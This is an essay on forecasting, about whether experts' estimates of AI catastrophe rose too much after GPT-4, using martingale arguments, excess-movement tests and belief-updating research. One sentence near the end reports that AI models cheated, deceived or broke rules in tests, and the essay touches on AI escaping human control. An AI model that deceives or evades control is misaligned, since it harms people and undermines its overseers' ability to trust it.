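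The martingale property doesn't cover such a series, because each estimate is about a different event. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) distinguish successive forecasts of one fixed target, which a martingale describes, from forecasts whose target keeps moving. The same problem affects forecasts of when AI will arrive. Bengio's "5 to 20 years" of August 2023 meant 2028 to 2043. Anyone who repeated the phrase three years later would be forecasting 2031 to 2046, though the estimate might sound unchanged.

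### The futures that leave no record

Conservation of expected evidence averages over all the futures a person considers possible, including those in which the catastrophe happens and the estimate rises to 100%. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody is left to record that rise. Every record anyone can examine comes from a future in which people survived, so recorded estimates should fall on average even when forecasters make no mistakes.

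It is easy to calculate how large this bias is. Let $p$ be your estimate of extinction by a fixed date, and $d$ the part of it that falls before someone next asks you. The average of your possible later estimates, counting only the futures in which you are there to answer, is

$$\frac{p - d}{1 - d}$$

With the 10% estimate for 2100 and constant risk, $d$ is 0.41% over three years, and the formula again gives 9.6%. The fall is the same as before because the jump to 100% that a catastrophe would have caused would exactly balance the reassurance people get from safe years.

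The bias can never be larger than $d$, so it matters only for people who thought extinction quite likely within the period, and few did. According to Hadshar, the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.02% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.0001%. For the expert, the missing futures could lower the recorded average by at most 0.02 percentage points. They can't explain a fall of several points between 2023 and 2026, except in someone who had put the chance of extinction in those three years at several percent or more. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could still record that their estimates of catastrophe had risen to 100%.

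Economists know a milder version as the "peso problem". Mexico had fixed its currency to the US dollar for more than twenty years, yet in the early 1970s Mexican banks had to pay depositors much more interest than American banks did. Depositors were worried that the peso would fall, and in 1976 the government let it float and it lost 46% of its value. A sample that ended in 1975 would leave out that fall, so the depositors would seem to have been wrong year after year.

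### Medians, ranges and most likely values

Even when every member of a group revises their estimate correctly, the group's median estimate can drift in a foreseeable direction. Suppose three researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 9%, 10% and 30%, and only the second is about to read a new report. She thinks it has an 80% chance of raising her estimate to 12% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 2%, which averages 10%. If her estimate rises, the median of the three is 12%. If it falls, the median becomes the first researcher's 9%. The expected median is therefore 11.4%, up from 10%, although nobody expects their own estimate to change on average. The mean of the three estimates is 16.3% now, and its expected value after the report is also 16.3%.

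The arithmetic behind the timeline cap also fails when applied to medians. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports a median of 1% among the superforecasters who answered, whereas the same people's median for extinction from AI without that assumption was 0.225%. A single person with both views could give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070. But the tournament's superforecasters already gave it about 21% by 2050, which would leave almost no chance of it arriving in the following twenty years. For the AI experts, the two medians were 6% and 2%, which would limit the chance of arrival to a third. This is probably because different people gave the median answers to different questions. The later question also covered extinction from any cause, not just AI.

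One person's median can drift as well. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that present methods will lead to AGI in 2040, and a 40% chance that they will fail and it will arrive in 2090. Your median is 2040. Once you learn whether the methods work, there is a 60% chance that your median will stay at 2040 and a 40% chance that it will move to 2090, so its expected value is 2060. You can expect your median to move twenty years later, on average, and still have no reason to change it today. Your probability that AGI will arrive before 2050 does follow the rule, because it will go to either 100% or zero, and its expected value is still 60%. Foster and Stine use probabilities of passing a fixed threshold, like this one, to test whether forecasts evolve as they should.

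The outcome a person considers most likely can change abruptly while their probabilities hardly move. Someone who gives 41% to one outcome and 39% to another can reverse their order with a small revision. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in 2025, and again in 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technological impact that goes up to ten. The experts' mean expected level rose by 0.2, but the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

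Ranges are even harder to interpret. A researcher who once said "10 to 50%" and now says "10 to 20%" may have lowered their estimate, or may always have favoured the bottom of the range and now feel surer of it. An onlooker needs single probabilities of a fixed event to test for drift. If the test combines several people's estimates, the onlooker needs the mean of answers from the same people each time.

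### Learning slowly about a changing process

*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) offers a more ambitious defence of one-way revisions. It argues that perfectly rational forecasters could have made the same persistent errors as professional forecasters of US interest rates. Economists have often taken such errors as proof that forecasters use information badly. Between 1981 and 2019, the professionals overestimated the interest rate on three-month US government debt by an average of 0.7 percentage points when looking a year ahead. They also tended to err in the same direction repeatedly. When rates were falling in the mid-1980s, for example, they kept predicting a recovery.

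Their model treats the interest rate $y_t$ as the sum of two parts that nobody can observe separately:

$$y_t = \mu_t + x_t$$

$\mu_t$ takes permanent steps up or down, and $x_t$ fades towards zero after each shock. A forecaster who sees the rate fall has to decide how much of the fall will last. The model's forecasters begin in 1951 believing that most movements are temporary, with half of the effect gone in about eight months. They update by Bayes' rule on the actual interest rates. Over the next several decades, large movements lasted far longer than the forecasters had initially expected, and the simulated forecasters made errors much like the real ones, including a year-ahead overestimate of 0.5 points.

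To find the cause, the economists simulated 500 histories from a known process, with forecasters who all applied Bayes' rule correctly. When the forecasters' initial beliefs were centred on the truth, their errors showed almost no pattern. When they initially expected movements to fade faster than they did, they appeared to underreact, and each revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction. When they initially expected movements to last longer than they did, they appeared to overreact. After almost 70 years of data, the forecasters who had underestimated persistence still substantially underestimated it, because a few quarters of interest rates provide little information about the long run.

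None of these forecasters could have used the pattern to improve their forecasts. At every date, they expected no pattern in their future errors, as conservation of expected evidence requires, and only someone who knew how the process really worked could have seen the drift. The homeowner who underestimated how many roofs leak would discover her mistake after a few dozen houses, but a forecaster of a slowly changing process may spend a whole career making revisions that look predictable in hindsight.

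AI forecasts show a similar pattern. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. Earlier bursts of progress in AI had ended in "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. A forecaster who knew this history might reasonably have treated each new success as partly temporary, and so revised a little in the same direction every time.

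Whether this excuses a forecaster depends on where their initial beliefs came from. Farmer and colleagues chose the 1951 beliefs by searching for those that best reproduced the real forecasters' errors, so their result shows that a rational person could have made these errors, not that the forecasters were rational. With enough freedom to choose the initial beliefs, one could defend a drift in either direction. Farmer and colleagues do have independent support for their choice. Long-term British government bonds never yielded more than 6% between 1727 and 1951, so a forecaster in 1951 had good reason to expect stability. They also found that vaguer initial beliefs would hardly have improved the forecasts' accuracy.

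The corresponding case for AI is weaker but has some merit. According to Farmer and colleagues, people learn quickly when a process repeats a regular pattern, as the seasons do. By 2020 researchers had published scaling laws, regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. Anyone who trusted them had better evidence about the next few years than interest rates ever gave. But the trends could also support a calmer view. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace a single run would have cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so some people concluded that progress would soon stall. The doubling time turned out to be longer, and the returns to computing power better, than they had thought.

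The defence also covers only people who responded fully to each piece of evidence. Bengio says that he understood the argument for danger and looked the other way, which is different from having a reasonable but unlucky starting point. The simulated forecasters knew that they were applying Bayes' rule correctly, so they could learn nothing from their past errors beyond what was already in the data. A real forecaster who has been surprised in the same direction five times also has evidence about their own habits, and should ask whether they are giving new results too little weight.

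Slow learning may excuse a drift in timelines in some cases, but even then it can explain a rise in catastrophe estimates only up to the timeline cap. Forecasters get frequent results from AI models that they can use to correct their view of how fast the technology is advancing, but these results are much less direct evidence of whether a system more capable than people would escape control.

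## What later decay, stability or rise would show

Suppose a researcher raised her estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 10% to 30% in the spring of 2023, and three years later she gives a new estimate for the same event. This comparison leaves out changing timelines for now, though they could justify some drift. Her new estimate could be lower, about the same or higher, and the probability of each outcome depends on which of the three accounts of 2023 is correct.

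### What each account predicts

Let $x$ be the estimate she gave after the jump. Let $w$ be the estimate that all her evidence warranted at that point, including anything she had known for years and ignored. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the gap between the two that she closes before anyone asks her again. News will arrive in the meantime, but someone who had weighed the 2023 evidence correctly would expect its effects to average zero. Her expected later estimate is then roughly

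$$\mathbb{E}[\text{later estimate}] = x + \lambda\,(w - x)$$

If she learned the right amount in 2023, $x$ equals $w$ and the expected change in her estimate is zero. If she overreacted, $w$ is below $x$ and her estimate should tend to fall toward $w$, reaching it only if she closes the whole gap. If she was correcting late and stopped too soon, $w$ is above $x$ and her estimate should tend to rise.

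| Account of the 2023 jump | Later fall | Little change | Further rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Possible, and balanced by the chance of a rise | Likely if little news arrives | Possible, and balanced by the chance of a fall |
| Overreaction | Expected as the excess wears off | Possible if the excess has not worn off yet | Unlikely without bad news |
| Late correction | Unlikely without good news | Likely if she had already caught up | Expected if she had stopped partway |

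Three years may not be long enough for $\lambda$ to be large. If she overreacted because talking with the machine was vivid, the impression may fade within months. But she may instead accept 30% as her starting point and apply Bayes' rule to whatever comes next, and then the error lasts much longer. Suppose the evidence warranted only 15%, and she now sees a test that comes out badly two times in three if catastrophe is coming and one time in three if it isn't. A bad result would raise her from 30% to 46%, and a good one would lower her to 18%. With a warranted probability of 15%, the bad result has a 38% chance, so on average this fairly informative test moves her only to 28.6%, which removes less than a tenth of her error.

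A quick decay in the estimates would mostly be evidence of a fading impression. If they had not decayed by 2026, that would count against this kind of overreaction, but hardly at all against an overreaction that fades more slowly.

### How much one later estimate is worth

Some invented numbers make this more precise. Suppose the researcher at 30% can later stand at 20%, 30% or 40%, with these chances:

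| Account | Later at 20% | Later at 30% | Later at 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 25% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Overreaction | 50% | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| Late correction | 10% | 40% | 50% | 34% |

If her estimate falls to 20%, the evidence favours overreaction over learning by 2 to 1. An onlooker who had thought the three accounts equally likely should now give overreaction 59%, learning 29% and late correction 12%. That is a real shift, but not enough to conclude that she overreacted. If her estimate stays at 30%, the evidence favours learning over each of the other two accounts by only 5 to 4, and doesn't show which of those two is more likely. A rise to 40% favours late correction over learning by 2 to 1.

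Tracking more people helps, because the ratios multiply if their later estimates are independent. Five independent falls would favour overreaction over learning by $2^5$, or 32 to 1. But forecasters who lowered their estimates after reading the same reassuring result are not independent, and five of them might provide little more evidence than one.

Five falls out of five would also be a lucky draw. Even if everyone had overreacted, the typical result from ten people would be five falls, four unchanged estimates and one rise. The unchanged estimates and the rise count against overreaction, so the ratio is

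$$2^5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.4 \approx 5$$

Ten independent forecasters would thus typically give only about 5 to 1. It would take about 21 of them to reach 32 to 1.

The invented probabilities also overstate the test's strength, because they make a learner's estimate equally likely to rise or fall. Someone at 30% should usually think a fall more likely than a rise. She might have a 60% chance of falling to 25% and a 40% chance of rising to 37.5%, which averages 30%. If overreaction made a fall 75% likely, observing one would favour overreaction by only 5 to 4.

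Selection can produce a decay even if nobody misjudged GPT-4. Carlsmith reports that his worry varies from day to day, and Katja Grace suggested to him that people may hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. Some researchers might have a considered view of 25% but say 20% on calm days and 30% on anxious ones. If journalists mainly quoted whoever sounded most alarmed, most of the estimates recorded in 2023 would be 30%, and the same people's next answers would average 25%. Anyone who selects forecasters because their estimates rose sharply in 2023 should expect some of this decay.

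### Why people might correct late

Carlsmith starts his explanation of late correction with the difference between believing something in the abstract and expecting it in your gut. He compares people who have only the abstract belief to young men leaving for a war. If asked, the young men might have said the trenches would be unpleasant and some of their friends would die. But they were surrounded by flags and smiling relatives, and some part of them didn't expect these things to happen.

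Carlsmith thinks he did the same with AI. He knew about scaling laws and expected language models to improve quickly, so the models of early 2023 should not have surprised him much, but using one still made him more frightened. A clearer example is his reaction to an April 2023 paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated world like that of the game *The Sims*, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw the picture, he felt it had become more likely that he lives in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed. He had been nearly certain he would see something like it, so seeing it could hardly be evidence, and his gut feeling was only adjusting to what he already believed.

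If this is common, it also explains why a correction might stop partway. Someone who has to see a capability before she can take it seriously will be frightened by GPT-4 and again by each later model. Her estimate would keep rising, even in response to models she had thought likely.

Carlsmith's own revision is one of the few for which the starting figure was published before the change. He worked it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he had first released in April 2021, by multiplying six conditional probabilities:

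$$65\% \times 80\% \times 40\% \times 65\% \times 40\% \times 95\% \approx 5\%$$

The first of these is the chance that the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070, and the last is the chance that a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe. He said he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit, and he called the numbers subjective and unstable. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%. ChatGPT came out six months later, so the vividness of talking with it can't have caused the increase.

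He says that in 2021 he should have given less than a 50% chance to an increase of that size. He may have received enough worrying evidence in between to justify it, he thinks, but he leans towards the explanation that he was wrong in 2021. Before publishing, he could have noticed that he would feel more worried than his numbers implied. His case is good evidence that late correction happens, at least to a careful person who is willing to admit it. It is weaker evidence about the 2023 rise, because Bengio and others had also been surprised by what the models could do.

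Gut reactions can also be too weak. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes react very little when a machine does something they had once expected to find alarming. Their everyday surroundings haven't changed, so it seems to them that this can't be the frightening thing they had in mind. People get used to things quickly. If a researcher's estimate fell from 30% in 2023 to 20% in 2026, the drop alone wouldn't show whether she had recovered from a fright or grown used to a danger she had briefly seen clearly.

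### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Economists have found that people sometimes overreact and sometimes underreact to new information, often in studies that seem to contradict each other. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) proposed that the reaction depends largely on how strong the information is.

In March 2021, 500 people did an online task with two decks of cards, one green and one purple. One deck had more spades and the other had correspondingly more diamonds. A computer chose a deck, with equal chances, and revealed the suit of one card from it. The participants then gave the probability that it had chosen each deck. If 95% of the green deck were spades and 95% of the purple deck were diamonds, a spade would be strong evidence for green. If both figures were 50.5%, a spade would be almost no evidence.

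Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. When the evidence was very weak, participants acted on average as if it were more than twice as strong as it was. When it was very strong, they acted as if it were about two-thirds as strong. Overreaction changed to underreaction when a deck had 64% of one suit, which makes a card of that suit about 1.8 times as likely to come from that deck as from the other. Earlier experiments like this had mostly found underreaction, and none of those using one such signal had tested decks more evenly mixed than 60 to 40.

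The pattern follows a simple curve. Let $S$ be the strength of the evidence, defined as the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The strength participants acted on was, on average,

$$\hat{S} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. People therefore tend to respond moderately, overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence.

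Two further experiments, each with 500 people, gave similar results. One repeated the card task with unequal starting chances. In the other, basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after it made or missed a shot. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, while one in the fourth can nearly decide the game. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight, and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

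People with money at stake did much the same. The economists studied more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. They couldn't know the correct probabilities, so they compared how much the market's probabilities moved with how much uncertainty was resolved. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. For the options, the switch came about ten trading days before expiry. An estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is very far from its outcome, and most daily news about AI is weak evidence of what that outcome will be. On this evidence, people who follow that news closely are likely to move their estimates too much.

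### Which kind of evidence was GPT-4?

For a single event, the distortion in the curve can produce large underreactions but only small overreactions, which is awkward for the overreaction account. The researcher started at 10%. If GPT-4 was weak evidence, only 1.2 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, she should have moved to 11.8%. With the average distortion she would have moved to 12.4%, an overreaction too small to notice. If GPT-4 was strong evidence, ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming, she should have moved to 53%, but with the average distortion she would have moved only to 37%.

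Suppose instead that she met ten separate pieces of weak evidence in early 2023, such as demonstrations, worried colleagues and strange conversations with chatbots, each 1.1 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Together they would justify raising her estimate from 10% to 22%. If she overrated each one as the average participant would, she would have reached 33%. Many such items also had the same source, and counting them separately would have raised her estimate further.

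In another part of the card experiment, though, participants reacted less to several cards shown at once than to one card of the same overall strength. This weakens the argument from accumulation and gives some support to late correction. Before ChatGPT, the evidence about AI progress had come in many separate papers and model releases, and people may have given it too little weight as a whole.

Participants also interpreted the same card very differently, and those who changed their estimates most had often overrated it. The best-known converts of 2023 became well known partly because their estimates had changed so much.

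GPT-4 was probably strong evidence about how soon machines would match people, as Bengio's surprise at its reasoning suggests, but it was much weaker evidence about whether a machine more capable than people would escape their control. If the laboratory pattern carries over, people shortened their timelines too little in 2023 and raised their estimate of the danger from advanced AI somewhat too much. Their timelines should then shorten further while their estimates of the danger drift down, and both changes could go unseen in a single catastrophe figure.

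This pattern may not apply to the 2023 rise. Augenblick and colleagues limit their theory to cases where people pay attention to the evidence, can easily tell which way it points, form a reasonable estimate of its strength and know that this estimate is imperfect. It is doubtful that people could easily tell which way the evidence pointed in this case. GPT-4's capability was alarming, but someone might take its ability to follow instructions in ordinary language as a hopeful sign for controlling such systems. When people are unsure which way evidence points, the theory generally predicts that they will underreact to it.

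Other research gives more support to overreaction. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) present a model in which people overreact when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy. The risk of AI catastrophe is a complex question, and GPT-4 was a noisy signal about it. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that participants given the same information underreacted when they inferred a hidden state of the world and overreacted when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. Judging how intelligent GPT-4 is resembles the first task, and estimating the probability of catastrophe resembles the second.

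*Base-rate neglect* is the tendency to give too little weight to what one believed before the latest evidence. It could also explain a jump from 10% to 30% on thin evidence, but it does not predict a later fall. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, describe a classic experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read short descriptions of people drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Participants told that 70% of the group were engineers said 55% on average, while those told 30% said 50%, a much smaller difference than the starting proportions justified.

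Benjamin and colleagues model this by raising the prior odds to a power $\alpha$ below one:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{strength of evidence} \times (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha}$$

Here the strength of evidence is the plain ratio of likelihoods, without the logarithm. With $\alpha = 0.5$, again as an illustration, the researcher treats her prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, as odds of 1 to 3. Evidence only 1.3 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not then takes her to 30%, when it should have taken her to 13%. She neglects her prior again when the next piece of news arrives. Even if that news is uninformative, her estimate rises from 30% to about 40%, because discounting her past opinion moves her towards even odds. Her estimate therefore rises after she overreacted in 2023, but under the table of predictions, that rise would count as evidence of late correction.

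The size of this effect depends on $\alpha$, the weight people give their priors. Augenblick and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at between 0.94 and 0.98 in the unequal-odds card task and the basketball task, which would make the effect tiny. But the participants saw those priors on a screen, and an opinion about AI formed years ago may be easier to neglect.

### The years after 2023 brought their own news

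The largest difficulty is that new evidence kept arriving while people reconsidered GPT-4. Between 2024 and late 2026, AI models went from answering questions to completing long programming projects alone. Developers and government testers reported models that cheated, deceived or broke rules in tests. Governments adopted new AI rules and dropped others, and companies made safety commitments of varying strength. A sensible person could have raised or lowered her estimate a lot because of these events, whatever she had done in 2023.

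Suppose the researcher learned exactly the right amount from GPT-4 and stands at 30%. Bad news that is 1.7 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not should then raise her estimate to 42%, and good news of the same strength should lower it to 20%. An onlooker who ignored the news would take the rise as a late correction and the fall as a sign that she had overreacted to GPT-4. To avoid that mistake, he would need to know how strong the later evidence was, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about GPT-4.

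A forecaster's expectations in 2023 can narrow the explanations for a later change in her estimate, because news should move her only as far as it surprises her. If she put the chance of catastrophe at 30% in 2023 and was 90% sure that models would be doing a programmer's full day of work by 2026, seeing them do it can multiply her estimate by at most 1/0.9, which raises it to about 33%. If she then says 45% and gives this as her only reason, either she had not fully taken her own forecast into account in 2023, which is the late-correction explanation, or she is now overreacting to something she expected. This check requires a record of what people expected, and few of those who gave catastrophe estimates in 2023 left one.

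An unchanged estimate is also hard to interpret when so much has happened. Opposing changes may have cancelled out. If GPT-4 warranted only 20% and the researcher's fright wore off, she would have fallen to 20%. The bad news described above would then have brought her back to 30%, and she would look steady in the record even though she had overreacted. She may also not have thought about the question since 2023, and may be repeating the number because an interviewer asked for it. Or she may feel committed to it, because a scientist who has told newspapers and legislators that the risk is 30% could be accused of causing a false alarm if she lowers the figure and could look unstable if she raises it.

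The reasons she gives can help tell these cases apart. If she now expects advanced AI sooner but thinks it easier to control, and the two changes offset, she has updated a good deal even though her estimate is still 30%. If she gives the same timeline and the same conditional risk as in 2023, after three years of large surprises about both, inattention or commitment is the more likely explanation.

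## Measuring whether estimates moved too much

It is hard to say whether a researcher who went from 10% to 30% after GPT-4 overreacted, because nobody knows exactly how far it should have moved a reasonable person. But there is a way to look for overreaction without knowing that. If someone's estimate swings between 20% and 70% for years and she ends up as unsure as when she began, she has either seen very unusual evidence or updated badly on ordinary evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this idea into a statistical test that requires only the probabilities themselves, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a draft of an article they published in 2021.

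### Movement and uncertainty

A person's *movement* is the sum of the squared changes in her probability:

$$M = \sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2$$

Her *uncertainty* at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50% and is zero when she is certain either way. *Excess movement* is her movement minus the drop in her uncertainty between the start and the end of the record. For a Bayesian, excess movement averages zero.

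Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and tracks the probability that both show heads. Her estimate starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin shows tails, her estimate drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it shows heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 in both cases. The first coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so her expected movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the coins remove.

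To see why this always works, take a single step from $p$ to $p'$. Its excess movement simplifies:

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (1-2p)(p'-p)$$

When her estimate is $p$, she already knows the factor $(1-2p)$, and the martingale property makes the expected value of $p'-p$ zero. The expected excess movement is therefore zero for every step and for any sum of steps. Foster and Stine derived the same result separately. In their experience, forecasts that move too much are more common than ones that move too little.

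The squaring matters because a Bayesian can cover almost any total distance in small enough steps. Kwa's argument in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* depends on this. A one-point step has a squared size of only 0.0001, so someone who starts at 50% and always moves by one point needs an average of 0.25/0.0001, or 2,500, steps to reach certainty. A reader replied that their estimate of doom often moved by 5 points within one to three weeks. There should be only about 100 steps of that size on average, or ten a year if the question takes ten years to settle, so the reader concluded that they were updating too much. The actual number of steps can be far from the average, though. Someone who starts at 1% and moves by one point at a time needs 99 steps on average, but has a 50% chance of needing just one.

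The rule still holds when we see only some of a person's estimates, because the gaps have the same effect as her news arriving in larger pieces. It therefore works for catastrophe estimates, which people mostly give in occasional interviews. Late correction is hard to detect, however, because someone who fails to notice a piece of evidence also passes the test. A homeowner who leaves a surveyor's letter unread until autumn produces the same record of estimates as one whose letter arrives in autumn. If she then takes the letter fully into account, her excess movement still averages zero.

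### What forecasters and betting markets do

In their draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their almost 600,000 probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Among those who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71, so excess movement seems to be a lasting habit.

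Careless reporting could explain some of the excess. But it could explain all of it only if the forecasters misstated probabilities near 50% by random errors with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which the economists considered implausible. The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, and stronger incentives might have made them more careful.

In betting markets, movement and uncertainty reduction were much closer to equal. On Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against each other, prices during about 286,000 sporting events moved 4.6% more than uncertainty fell. When the economists removed the smallest trades, the excess fell to 1.2%. A market price combines many people's bets, so individual errors may partly cancel. Augenblick and colleagues also found that such prices overreact early and underreact late, and these errors offset each other in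 the average.

Researchers who give catastrophe estimates are individuals with little money at stake, so they probably resemble the volunteers more than the market. If their estimates moved 20% too much, that would be typical of human forecasters and would not be evidence that they had overreacted to GPT-4 in particular.

Several errors can make estimates move too much. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster whose estimate is 20% before she sees the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. Suppose the 20% is her probability of catastrophe. The test has a 32% chance of pointing to catastrophe, and the last column of the table shows the average of her two possible estimates, weighted by the chance of each result.

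| How she updates | After a good result | After a bad result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 6% | 50% | 20% |
| Treats the result as two independent results | 2% | 80% | 27% |
| Gives half weight to her earlier view | 11% | 67% | 29% |
| Gives half weight to the result | 11% | 33% | 18% |
| Gives double weight to her earlier view | 2% | 20% | 7% |

The second and third rows describe overreaction and base-rate neglect. In both, her average estimate moves towards 50%, which means her estimates move too much. In the last two rows, the average moves away from 50%, and her estimates move too little.

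Someone can make these errors and still be well calibrated. For example, a forecaster might forget everything except the latest test result but interpret that result correctly. When she says 80%, she is right 80% of the time, but she never settles on an answer, and the total movement in her estimates grows without limit.

### A record of 10%, 50% and 15%

Suppose a researcher put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% in 2022, at 50% in the spring of 2023 and at 15% in 2026. Her movement is

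$$0.40^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.2825$$

Her uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.1275, so her excess movement is 0.2825 + 0.0375 = 0.32. Her estimates seem to have moved too much, because a Bayesian who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of only 0.09, even if she follows the question until it is settled.

But a few people with large movements can balance many with small ones. Since movement is never negative, an average of 0.09 limits how often it can reach 0.2825:

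$$P(M \ge 0.2825) \le \frac{0.09}{0.2825} \approx 32\%$$

Up to about 32% of Bayesians who start at 10% could move this much, so her record doesn't justify rejecting the idea that she is Bayesian. The limits on how far a credence may climb give a tighter figure for this particular pattern. She had at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%, and from there at most a 50/85 chance of falling back to 15%, so the chance of both was at most about 12%. This calculation is a little unfair to her because it tests a pattern chosen after seeing her record, and 12% is still well above the 5% cutoff that statisticians usually use. According to Augenblick and Rabin, a single record that starts at 10% can be rejected only if its movement exceeds 1.64. To exceed that, she would have to climb to 50% and fall back to 15% seven times.

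Applying the formula to each step shows that all of her excess movement came from the climb from 10% to 50%, which contributed (1 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.32. The fall from 50% to 15% contributed (1 − 1) × (−0.35) = 0. Any move that starts at 50% reduces uncertainty by exactly the square of its size, so it adds no excess movement, even though most people would take this fall as the clearest sign that she had overreacted.

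Most catastrophe estimates are below 50%, where each rise adds to excess movement and each fall subtracts from it. A one-point rise has a weight of 0.8 from 10%, 0.4 from 30% and zero from 50%. For estimates below 50%, excess movement is therefore a weighted measure of upward drift.

This makes excess movement a poor guide to what happened after 2023. If a researcher's record begins just after the jump, at 30%, and she then falls to 20% as the overreaction account predicts, her excess movement is −0.04. If she rises to 40%, as the late-correction account predicts, it is +0.04. Anyone who treated positive values as evidence of overreaction would therefore favor the wrong account in both cases. Including her earlier jump from 10% to 30% adds 0.16, but the result then mostly reflects her increased worry in 2023, which was already known. This problem was much smaller in the geopolitical data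 because the 291 different questions gave forecasters many separate surprises in both directions.

### Tests for reversals and for stubbornness

Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test is one of a family. Whatever a Bayesian already knows, the expected next change in her estimate is zero. If an onlooker multiplies that change by any number the Bayesian could have known beforehand, the product still averages zero. Each choice of number gives a test for a different fault.

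| Test | Multiply the next change by | What a departure from zero indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | Estimates trend in one direction |
| Excess movement | $1-2p$ | Estimates are pulled towards 50% or pushed away from it |
| Reversal | The previous change | Changes tend to be undone or repeated |
| Regression on the prior | The prior's distance from the group's average | High estimates change differently from low ones |

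The reversal test uses the fall that the excess movement measure leaves out. For the record of 10%, 50% and 15%, the product of the two changes is 0.40 × (−0.35) = −0.14. A negative average over many records would mean that people tend to partly reverse their most recent change. Augenblick and Rabin accept that this kind of test is probably better at detecting people who overreact and soon correct themselves.

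The excess-movement test was better than the reversal test at detecting more lasting habits. Its developers simulated forecasters who treated every signal as 1.2 times as strong as it was. With 100 records, the excess-movement test detected the fault in 62% of simulations and the reversal test in only 14%. The reversal test also depends on when people give their estimates. If a fright takes two years to fade and a researcher answers every month, each monthly change is too small to show much of a reversal.

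In these simulations, a simple drift test was almost useless for detecting overreaction but was the best at detecting a bad starting point. When forecasters updated correctly but began at 60% instead of the accurate 50%, the drift test detected the error in 52% of simulations with 100 records, while the excess-movement test detected it in 6%, barely more than its false alarm rate. If the estimates from before 2023 were simply too low, the drift test, which averages the later changes, is more likely to show it than either of the more elaborate tests.

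The last test in the table asks whether a person's change depends on where she started. It fits a straight line to many cases:

$$\text{change} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{earlier estimate} + \text{error}$$

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used the slope $\beta_1$ to study how language models reason. The models answered questions about future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum and the acceptance of academic papers. A separate model scored how confident each answer sounded at the beginning and at the end. The slope was usually positive across models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, which means that a model leaning towards one answer at the start tended to lean further towards it by the end. The paper calls this *belief entrenchment*. Cautious opening sentences could produce the same pattern, but that explanation is less likely because a higher slope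 went with less accurate forecasts where the correct answers were available.

The same regression can compare people's 2023 catastrophe estimates with their later ones. Suppose four researchers gave estimates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in 2023, and now give 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The slope is −0.5 because the highest estimates fell most, as they would if those researchers had overreacted most. If all four estimates had instead fallen by 5 points, the slope would be zero and the intercept $\beta_0$ would be −5 points. Conservation of expected evidence requires both to be zero. The Martingale Score leaves out the intercept, which could matter more than the slope for a group that may have overreacted together.

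### How many records are enough

To combine records, Augenblick and Rabin average the excess movement and compare that average with its usual random variation. After simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of possible changes, they advise using the test only when total movement across the records is at least 3. At that level, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate below 7.5% for 93% of the mixtures.

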